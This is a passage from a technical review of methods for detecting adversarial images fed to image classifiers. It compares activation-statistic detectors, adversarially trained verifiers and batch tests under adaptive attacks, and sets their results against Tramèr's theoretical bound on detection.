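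Results may differ for adversarially trained classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to alter an image so that such a classifier gives it the logits of an image from another class, and they leave open how well the noise test would work on these classifiers.

They also tested a set of detectors, one per class, that Yin and colleagues had trained adversarially, and had expected them to hold up. In one version, a separate classifier makes the prediction and the detector for that class checks it. The original attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, although only the one for the predicted class mattered. A better objective lowered accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% at a 5% false-positive rate. In the version where the detectors choose the class, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than standard adversarial training achieves. Stronger versions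 of the attack lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so the defense was only partially broken.

An attack that adds the classifier's loss to the detector's loss can also waste effort, because it may keep improving on one goal after reaching it. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that works on one goal at a time and avoids changes that undo progress on the other. Against four more detectors, this attack reduced both the detection rate and the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

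### An activation detector under direct attack

The most relevant recent test is the November 2026 study by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, which includes a logistic regression on the classifier's activations. This is about the simplest detector one can build from unit responses. Three of their other detectors also use no second network:

- Diagonal Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the averages for a class, relative to their normal spread.
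- Energy combines all the logits into one score.
- Maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

The classifier was a ResNet-18, trained three times from different random starting points. For each detector, the attacker used 80 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255, to reach a chosen wrong class and lower that detector's score. Each test used 1,000 successful adversarial images, spread evenly over the ten target classes and made only from images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The attacks reached the target class at least 96.4% of the time.

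Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the TPR at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 3.03%, 0.00% | 8.26%, 0.00% | 36.96%, 0.00% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 0.55%, 0.00% | 16.17%, 1.43% | 11.83%, 0.17% |
| Energy | 1.92%, 0.60% | 7.00%, 2.37% | 1.16%, 0.07% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 2.72%, 0.50% | 9.10%, 2.27% | 1.63%, 0.03% |

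The activation detector caught nothing on any of the three collections, except that with separate thresholds for each predicted class it caught about 2% of the CIFAR-10 images (a bypass rate of 98.00%). Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report how it does against fixed attacks, so we can't tell how much the adaptive attack weakened it. But simple activation detectors have often done well against PGD, so it would be surprising if this one were useless against fixed attacks.

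An AUC this far below 50% arises because the attacker keeps lowering the score after the image already looks ordinary, as probably happened to the reused detectors in the GraphRectify tests. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adversarial scores have the same spread. A fixed attack that produces a mean of 3 gives an AUC of 98%. If an adaptive attack moves the mean to −2.66, the AUC is

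$$\Phi\left(\frac{-2.66}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 3\%.$$

In this example, a detector that flagged unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones would catch about 76% of the adversarial images at a 5% false-positive rate. It still wouldn't be secure, because an attacker who knew the new rule would stop lowering the score at 0. An AUC far below 50% is best read as a sign that the attacker lowered the scores more than necessary.

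On STL-10, the activation detector's AUC was much higher, at 37%, but it still detected none of the adversarial images, probably because their scores clustered in the range typical of ordinary images.

The results for GraphRectify and the detectors trained from scratch alongside it seem to contradict these findings. These detectors also use channel averages, yet Vashagh and Razavi-Far report average AUCs of about 90% for them on CIFAR-10 when the attacker also targets the detector. They are more complex than a logistic regression and may have been trained on similar attacks. The attacks on them may also have been weaker. Because the two papers test different activation detectors, comparing their results doesn't show which explanation is right.

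### A verifier trained against the attacker

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own defence in the November study is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attacker repeatedly makes images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier, and the verifier learns to give these images their original labels. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) had already described training a detector this way, as a game in which the attacker adjusts the image and the defender adjusts the detector.

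The suspicion score is one minus the probability the verifier gives the classifier's prediction. If the classifier labels an image "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. An attacker has to make both networks support the same wrong class.

| Images | Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L-infinity | 79.10% | 21.53% | 38.83% | 57.23% |
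| SVHN | PGD, L-infinity | 80.80% | 24.80% | 41.73% | 56.90% |
| STL-10 | PGD, L-infinity | 79.86% | 28.97% | 46.90% | 51.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW, L2 | 64.54% | 1.43% | 2.73% | 95.63% |
| SVHN | CW, L2 | 71.51% | 1.60% | 2.37% | 94.53% |
| STL-10 | CW, L2 | 87.87% | 47.23% | 62.00% | 37.60% |

This is far better than the activation detector, but more than half of the L-infinity attacks still get through. APGD gave almost the same results as PGD, as did AutoAttack images refined to evade the verifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far count these as unseen attacks. The procedures were unseen, but all three attacks use the same budget and have nearly the same objective.

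On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the verifier catches fewer L2 attacks than random flagging would, even though its AUC is well above 50%. This can happen if the adversarial scores are higher than most benign scores but just below the threshold.

STL-10 is probably an exception because its images are larger, so an L2 budget of 3.0 is spread over more pixels and changes each one less. At the dataset's normal size of 96 × 96 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 would give an L2 distance of about 5.2, so the L2 attacker can make a smaller total change than the L-infinity attacker. The reverse is true for the smaller CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

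The verifier also used unit statistics in training. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far chose up to 256 activations that best distinguish real members of the class from adversarial images that target it, and stored the median and spread of each as the class's "activation signature". The training attacker tried to match the target class's signature, which should have made the training images harder to recognise. The detector doesn't use signatures after training.

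The ablations show that the adversarial training did nearly all the work. Without it, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.66% to 0.98% and the bypass rate rose from 53.80% to 99.80%. Dropping the signatures, on the other hand, *improved* detection:

| Images | AUC with signatures | AUC without | Bypass rate with signatures | Bypass rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.10% | 83.24% | 57.23% | 51.07% |
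| SVHN | 80.50% | 85.54% | 56.35% | 53.15% |

Signatures did make the verifier more accurate on unaltered images. They may have led the training attacker away from the images most damaging to the verifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried only one nonzero weight for the signature term, so a different weight might do better.

The verifier takes the image itself as input and has learned to label altered images correctly. It is essentially an adversarially trained classifier used to check another classifier's answers, so its success is not evidence that unit statistics can detect adversarial images. This design may also be why it did so much better than the repeatedly retrained detector of Hosseini and colleagues, whose only input was the logits of a classifier that an attacker can easily manipulate.

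Like others of its kind, the adversarially trained network loses accuracy on unaltered images, labeling 85.70% of them correctly on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.43% for the classifier. The two-network design still gives users the classifier's more accurate predictions, though it flags about 5.5% of benign images.

### Two detectors that reportedly survived

Ptolemy compares the path of important activations with a stored path for the predicted class. Gan and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew how it works. Choosing a path involves ranking activations, which has no useful gradient, so their attacker tried to copy all the activations of a benign image from another class. An exact copy would have the same path. The attacker tried five such images and kept the best match. Detection on AlexNet got worse as the attacker matched more layers, but Ptolemy still caught most of the images.

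There are several reasons to think that this attack was weak:

- It demands much more than it needs to. An attacker only has to keep the image's important activations within the broad class path. Copying one particular image is far harder.
- When the attacker matched only three layers, Ptolemy caught the images *more* easily than ordinary fixed attacks. An attacker who knows the detector should do better than one who ignores it, so this suggests a poor objective.
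- The attack had no perturbation budget, and the average squared change was 0.007. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about 0.08, or 21/255. An attack that makes changes this large and still gets caught probably isn't finding the best images available to it.

Gan and colleagues call the test a best effort and argue that trying every possible perturbation would take far too long. This is true but not very relevant, because Hashemi and colleagues evaded SafetyNet's discrete codes without an exhaustive search.

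The second report comes from Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*. A residual network, such as a ResNet, is a series of blocks that each add a change to the previous activations. Their detector records two numbers per block, the average squared size of the change and its cosine similarity with a vector of ones. If $r$ is the change, with $d$ values, the second number is

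$$\cos(r, \mathbf{1}) = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sqrt{d}\,\|r\|_2} = \frac{\text{mean of } r}{\text{root mean square of } r}.$$

The detector is similar to one that uses average activation, but it averages over a whole block instead of one unit. A random forest classifies each image as adversarial or not from these averages. Against the fixed CW attack on CIFAR-10, the detector caught about 99% of the images that fooled a ResNet-110.

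Karkar and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, both starting from CW images that the detector had caught. In the first, the attacker could see only whether the detector flagged an image. This attack got 16.5% of the caught images past the detector on an ordinary network, and 6.8% on a network trained to move its activations as little as possible from block to block. In the second, the attacker knew which numbers the detector uses and got 14% through on the specially trained network. The first attack reduced detection to about 82% on the ordinary network, which is below the 85% that Karkar and colleagues give as the worst case.

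The stronger attack first looked for a set of detector inputs that the forest would accept, then for an image that produced those inputs. But many other sets would also pass, and some would be easier to produce. This is a milder version of the mistake in the Ptolemy test. Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for random forests would probably do better. They didn't run adaptive attacks on their best detector, which combines two forests.

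Both reports show that evading these detectors takes some effort. In each case, though, the main obstacle was a step without useful gradients, so the reports don't show that images which evade the detectors are rare.

DeepProv and NeuroTrace have no reported adaptive tests. For NeuroTrace, the time an attack would take may be part of the reason. If extracting one graph takes about 18 seconds, an 80-step attack would take 24 minutes per image, or nearly 17 days for 1,000 images. An attacker could avoid most of that time by training a fast imitation of the detector, as Hashemi and colleagues did.

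### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a detector that is robust up to a distance $\epsilon$ can build a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$, although the classifier may be extremely slow. The gap in difficulty between detection and classification is therefore smaller than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

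Here "detector" means the whole system, which either labels an image or flags it. The detector is robust on an original image if it labels that image correctly without flagging it, and if it either correctly labels or flags every altered version within distance $\epsilon$.

Suppose a system is robust on a photograph of a frog up to 8/255, and an attacker changes the photograph by at most 4/255. The new classifier works like this:

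1. It runs the system on the received image. If the system accepts the image, the classifier outputs the system's label.
2. If the system flags the image, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of the received one for any that the system accepts, and outputs the label of the one it finds.

The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is within 4/255 of the received image and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original. Within that distance the system never accepts a wrong label, so the answer must be "frog". The same reasoning shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

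Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust up to $\epsilon$ by flagging an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. This detector also flags any benign image on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on benign images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

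Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. A system can fail by flagging a benign image, missing an attack or mislabelling an unaltered image, so its accuracy under attack is at least

$$1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{ordinary error rate}).$$

On CIFAR-10, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a 20% false-positive rate, missed 19% of attacks, and had a 5% error rate on ordinary images. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives an accuracy of at least 56%. The table compares such accuracies with those of the best classifiers Tramèr found for perturbations half as large.

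| Detector and images | Budget | Implied accuracy of the system | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 96% or more | 85% |
| NIC, ImageNet | L-infinity, 2/255 | 68% or more | 55% |
| Raghuram, CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% or more | 10% |
| Roth, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% or more | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, the reported results would imply a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of those results came from fixed attacks, so the natural explanation is that better attacks would have succeeded. Raghuram and colleagues did use adaptive attacks, but on MNIST they reported good detection at an L2 perturbation limit larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker can often replace the image with one of a different digit.

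Passing the check is no guarantee of robustness. Roth's detector passes it, and Tramèr and colleagues still reduced its detection rate to 0%.

NeuroTrace's results would fail the check badly if they were read as covering every possible attack. Its detector for PGD flagged 4% of benign images and missed about 0.5% of attacks at a budget of up to 0.3. Even after subtracting ten percentage points for the classifier's ordinary mistakes, those rates would imply a classifier with about 85% accuracy at a budget of 0.15. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% accuracy at a budget of about 0.05. Ben Hmida and Khan don't claim robustness to every attack, but the comparison shows how far a result against a fixed attack can be from a worst-case result.

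The 2026 verifier looks much more believable. Its 5.55% false-positive rate and 57.23% bypass rate, together with the classifier's 7% error rate, imply an accuracy of about 30% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. By the reverse construction, the 79% classifier in the last row of the table would already give a slow detector with 79% accuracy at that budget. The verifier's failure against L2 attacks isn't surprising either, since the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was only 30% accurate at an L2 budget of 1.45, and those attacks allowed about twice that.

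The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors, because the search in step 2 is generally intractable for a neural network. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier matched it. Tramèr doubts that this gap offers much hope, because there is no known way to use extra computing time to make a classifier more robust. The limit seems to be training data, and the construction needs no more of it than the detector did.

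The factor of two also means that detectors can still have a real advantage over classifiers, because classifying correctly at 4/255 is considerably easier than at 8/255. Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee for each image, closely match this factor. One certified classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at 8/255.

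The proof also requires a distance for which two changes of size $\epsilon/2$ never add up to more than $\epsilon$. This holds for the L2 and L-infinity distances, but not for the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels an attacker may overwrite. The theorem therefore gives no limit on how well a detector could do against patches.

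## Failures that need no informed attacker

A detector can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. The attack may be smaller than those in the tests, or of a different kind. Harmless images may look abnormal, or a unit may have no clear "normal" activation to compare against.

### Smaller perturbations

When Ben Hmida and colleagues tested DeepProv on CIFAR-10, and Ben Hmida and Khan tested NeuroTrace, both let attacks change each pixel value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual budget of 8/255. Detection could be much worse at the usual budget. As a rough calculation, a suspicion score that separates benign from adversarial images by four standard deviations at a budget of 0.3 has an AUC of 99.8%. If that gap shrank in proportion to the budget, it would be 0.42 standard deviations at 8/255, and the AUC would be 62%. This probably exaggerates the drop, because a successful attack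 has to change the final activations enough to flip the label, however small its budget.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, measured detection at budgets from 8/255 down to 1/255. Their detectors judge a batch of images at once by comparing the batch's activations in the last hidden layer with those of a benign reference set. An earlier test, SAMMD, roughly compares the average activations of the two sets. USAD instead combines the spread of activations across the images with how much each image's activations vary when the detector adds slight random noise to the image 200 times.

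The table gives the share of batches each test flags on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate. Every batch has 50 images, all adversarial.

| Attack and test | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, SAMMD | 19.2% | 20.0% | 38.1% | 83.2% | 98.6% |
| PGD, USAD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CW, SAMMD | 14.7% | 13.9% | 30.0% | 47.8% | 94.8% |
| CW, USAD | 52.8% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

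Both tests look excellent at 8/255, but the comparison of averages misses more than 80% of the batches at 1/255. A detector that judges one image at a time has much less evidence than these tests, which judge batches. The figures for the smallest budgets are also rather uncertain. In two further experiments by Zhou and colleagues, USAD flagged about 78% of PGD batches at 2/255 rather than 92.5%.

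Single-image detection also gets harder as the perturbation budget shrinks. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested EPS-AD, a detector based on a diffusion model (a kind of image generator), against attacks it hadn't seen. Its average AUC was 94% at budgets of 16/255 and 8/255, but notably lower at 4/255.

The pattern reverses for a detector that must catch every attack within a budget, because a larger budget means more possible perturbations to rule out. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change as the image changes. If the predicted class leads by a wide enough margin, no small perturbation can have produced that lead. On MNIST, its two detectors caught every attack, but their false-positive rate rose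 from below 3% for L2 budgets up to 0.2 to about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of 2.05 to fool their undefended MNIST network, so covering typical attacks on a similar network would raise many false alarms.

The obvious remedy is to report detection at several budgets, including the smallest at which the attack still works. Training on subtle attacks might also help, since RAID did much better when trained on L2 attacks and tested on its large L-infinity attacks than the other way round.

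### Traces of one kind of attack

A detector may rely on a side effect of the particular attacks or images used to test it. Carlini and Wagner found a clear case in a 2017 detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which uses principal components, the main patterns of variation among images. On MNIST, adversarial images made unusual use of the last components. These components mostly describe the black border pixels, which attacks turn slightly grey. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images. An attacker could also avoid detection on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged.

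Different detectors also have different blind spots. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, collected results for eight earlier detectors alongside their own. These are some of the CIFAR-10 figures:

| Detector | FGSM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng's least significant components | 99.9% | 84.6% | 94.3% |
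| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 20.8% | 77.4% | 98.1% |
| Huang's random input responses | 77.2% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

The earlier results seem to come from separate papers, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The first two detectors do worse on the minimal-change attacks, DeepFool and CW, while the last two do better on them. Feature squeezing simplifies the image and checks whether the prediction changes, and Huang's method adds random noise. Both probably benefit because minimal-change attacks stop close to the boundary between classes.

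Training a detector on a harder attack doesn't always enable it to catch that attack. The first stage of Li's cascade caught 80% of images from an older attack with no false positives, but it did poorly on CW images even after Carlini and Wagner trained it on them. Two other detectors, by Grosse and Gong, caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA images, but on CIFAR-10 they needed a 40% false-positive rate to catch 70% of CW images.

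Another option is to train on benign images alone, as NIC does. USAD also needs no adversarial images, and it flagged nearly all batches in which an attack had changed only 10 to 100 pixels. But against attacks that limit the L1 distance, the sum of all the changes, one of its two statistics did much worse than the other. At the smallest limit, the spread of activations detected 97.7% of batches, and the response to noise detected only 23.1%. A detector trained without attacks can still miss some of them, because its designers have to choose what to measure.

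In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect common to many attacks. They measured how much each altered image's activations differed from the original's at every layer. If the average squared change is 0.010 in one layer, 0.012 in the next and 0.060 in the one after, the change has grown by factors of 1.2 and 5. They checked whether any growth factor exceeded a limit estimated from harmless transformations. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, at least one factor did so for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly transformed ones. On average, the largest factor made up 70% of the total.

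The comparison with harmless changes makes this better evidence of a specific effect than DeepProv's box plots. But a detector can't measure this growth without the original image, so Yun and colleagues use an indirect test. They train small networks on benign images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. They treat an image as suspicious if the reconstruction error is large and concentrated in a few layers.

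### Harmless images that look abnormal

Some detectors respond mainly to whether an image has been altered. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas compare the classifier with a second network that receives a JPEG-compressed copy of the image. Their detector flagged all 10,000 FGSM images on CIFAR-10, including the 62.7% on which the attack had failed and the classifier still gave the correct label. Such a detector might also flag harmless alterations, as SafetyNet did with heavily compressed images.

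Results for noise are mixed. Moderate noise made Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos's histogram detector raise many more false alarms. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.43% accuracy under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with common kinds of image damage. If half of the test images were adversarial, the reported precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.96 imply a false-positive rate of about 3%. Good results under noise may not carry over to blur, fog and compression, which alter images in other ways.

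Even undamaged new photographs can cause false alarms. Zhou and colleagues tested their two statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign batches, the response to noise flagged 7.8% and the spread of activations flagged 9.8%. With the thresholds raised to flag only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, the two statistics still caught 99.6% and 99.9% of PGD batches at 4/255, respectively.

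That remedy needs examples of the new images in advance. Larger batches would also make the original problem worse, because they make these tests better at detecting any real difference, whether an attack or a new camera caused it.

Benign images that confuse the classifier also cause false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) describes a detector that removes noise from an image and checks whether the label changes. One of its false alarms was an ambiguous image that the classifier labelled "lemon" after the detector removed the noise. The paper attributes this error to the image rather than to the classifier or the detector, but a user would still get a false alarm.

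The second score of Yun and colleagues shows how such false alarms can arise. They apply slight learned transformations to the image and calculate, for each one,

$$\log(H \cdot \Delta_{\text{output}}) - \log(\Delta_{\text{features}}).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the original prediction, a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. $\Delta_{\text{output}}$ is the squared distance between the class probabilities after the transformation and a prediction that gives the original label 100%, and $\Delta_{\text{features}}$ is the average squared change in the hidden activations. (Tiny constants, omitted here, keep the logarithms finite.)

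Two benign images can score differently even if the transformation leaves their class probabilities unchanged and changes their hidden activations by the same amount. Suppose the classifier gives its chosen class 99% on the first image and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, so $H$ is 0.078 and $\Delta_{\text{output}}$ is 0.00011. If it is split evenly between two classes on the second, $H$ is 0.69, $\Delta_{\text{output}}$ is 0.5, and the second image scores about 10.6 higher.

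Many false alarms may therefore fall on images the classifier would have got wrong anyway. This isn't necessarily bad if the system passes flagged images to a person. But it means a test restricted to images the classifier labels correctly and confidently, like the one for Neural Fingerprints, will probably understate the false-positive rate.

A detector can also have a low overall false-positive rate and still be unusable for a rare class. If a class makes up 2% of images and the detector flags 20% of its benign members, those false alarms add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, which could still be as low as 1%.

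A separate threshold for each class would help, but it requires enough benign images. Yun and colleagues give a standard rule for setting a threshold from $n$ benign scores. For a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For a 1% rate, 50 images give $k = 51$, but there is no 51st score to use as the threshold. A class needs at least 99 benign images, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score among them. The rule also assumes that future benign images come from the same source as these, which would not hold for images from a new camera.

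### Alarms when attacks are rare

NeuroTrace's detector for PGD had a true-positive rate of 90.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a million images include 100 attacks and 999,900 benign images. The first row of the table shows the results of applying these rates to those million images, and the other rows show the effect of improving one of the two rates.

| TPR | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
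|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 1% | 90.5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90.5% | 0.1% | 90.5 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90.5% | 0.009% | 90.5 | 90 | 50% |

Catching every attack would barely help. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 33,000 benign images to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, and NeuroTrace's tests used at most a few hundred.

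Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas at least aim for this range, since they set their CIFAR-10 threshold so that all 10,000 clean test images pass. For new images from the same source, the expected false-positive rate would be at most about 0.01%.

A second detector could check the first one's alarms. If both had the rates in the first row and made independent errors, both would flag 82 of the 100 attacks and 100 benign images, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. But an unusual benign image may well trigger both. If the second detector flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms, 2,000 would remain and only 4% of alarms would be real.

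Testing batches works well when attacks arrive together, but not when they are as rare as in the table. Zhou and colleagues mixed PGD images, made with a budget of 8/255, into benign batches. The table shows how often USAD flagged these batches. With no attacks, we would expect it to flag about 5% of them.

| Adversarial share of the batch | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
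| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | – | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Ten attacks among 1,000 images are nearly invisible to the test. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the adversarial share requires roughly four times as much data. The amount of data depends on both the batch, with $m$ images, and the reference set, with $n$, through the effective sample size

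$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n+m}.$$

Because there were only 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 images raised the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and no batch could raise it above 100.

If one image in 10,000 is an attack, the share is 1,000 times smaller than in the first row. By the same rule, the test would need a million times as much data to do equally well, or tens of millions of images in both the batch and the reference set. Batching images by user might be more practical. Someone running an attack such as Square has to submit many altered images, so attacks could be common in that person's batch even if they are very rare overall.

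### Units with several typical values

A unit's average activation can be misleading even for benign images. Suppose a unit's activation is close to 0.2 on half of benign images and close to 2.0 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. Its average is 1.1, and its overall standard deviation is about 0.9. A detector that measures distance from the average would rate 1.1 as perfectly normal, although benign images almost never produce it, and would rate 2.0, one of the unit's two usual values, as about one standard deviation too high.

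DeepProv partly allows for this when it chooses the reference value for a repair. Ben Hmida and colleagues first check the standard deviation of the unit's rescaled benign activations. If it is large, they use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each observed activation and adds the bumps together. They treat the peaks of the resulting curve as the unit's typical values and pick one at random, favouring the higher peaks.

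This avoids the meaningless middle value, but two narrow peaks can have the same standard deviation as one broad one. The random choice can also be wrong for a particular image. In the example, a repair would have an even chance of setting the unit to 0.2 on an image where it should output 2.0.

A detector can use the density curve more directly by flagging activations that fall between the peaks. Using a separate curve for each predicted class should help further, because the peaks may reflect different classes. Some units will still have several peaks within one class, perhaps because, for example, some trucks face the camera and others are side-on. The per-class histograms of Merlo and colleagues handle both cases.

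### Transformers and smooth activation functions

The idea of a unit firing fits ReLU networks best, because a ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input. Most vision transformers use a smooth function instead, usually GELU:

$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It outputs small negative numbers for negative inputs, so a rule that counts any nonzero output would count almost every unit on every image. A threshold at zero still separates positive from negative inputs, but it no longer separates a response from silence.

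The size of a negative output is also ambiguous. Inputs of −0.1 and −2 both give about −0.046, so a unit just below the threshold can look the same as one far below it. A detector could avoid this by reading the input to GELU, but it would still need a threshold, and there is no obvious choice.

A transformer also processes an image as a sequence of patches, so each unit has a value for every patch. The common model ViT-B/16 divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and adds one extra position that collects information for the prediction. Averaging a unit's values over the patches could give quite different activation statistics from reading only its value at the extra position.

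Recent detectors for transformers avoid the question by using continuous values. In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. They found that attention falls on different regions in adversarial images than in ordinary ones. The detector's AUC was above 95% for each of six attacks. Yun and colleagues report that their method also works on a ViT-B/16.

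Zhou and colleagues' batch tests did even better on a transformer than on a convolutional network. The table shows the share of ImageNet batches flagged at a budget of only 1/255, again with 50 adversarial images per batch.

| Attack | ResNet-50, SAMMD | ResNet-50, USAD | ViT-B/16, SAMMD | ViT-B/16, USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.1% | 13.5% | 73.2% | 100% |
| PGD | 9.0% | 21.7% | 54.5% | 100% |
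| CW | 5.5% | 64.0% | 47.2% | 100% |
| AutoAttack | 10.7% | 74.8% | 69.1% | 100% |

The reason for the gap is unclear, but the same small budget may move the transformer's final activations much further. Some statistics benefit less than others. Against FGSM on the transformer, the spread of activations alone flagged 81% of batches at 3/255 but only 64% at 8/255, so the larger perturbation was harder to detect with this statistic. USAD still caught every batch because the response to noise flagged them all.

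These results suggest that the strength of internal responses can reveal attacks on transformers too, at least when the attacker ignores the detector. They provide little evidence about firing frequency, because none of these detectors counts how often units fire. Ben Hmida and Khan leave transformers to future work.
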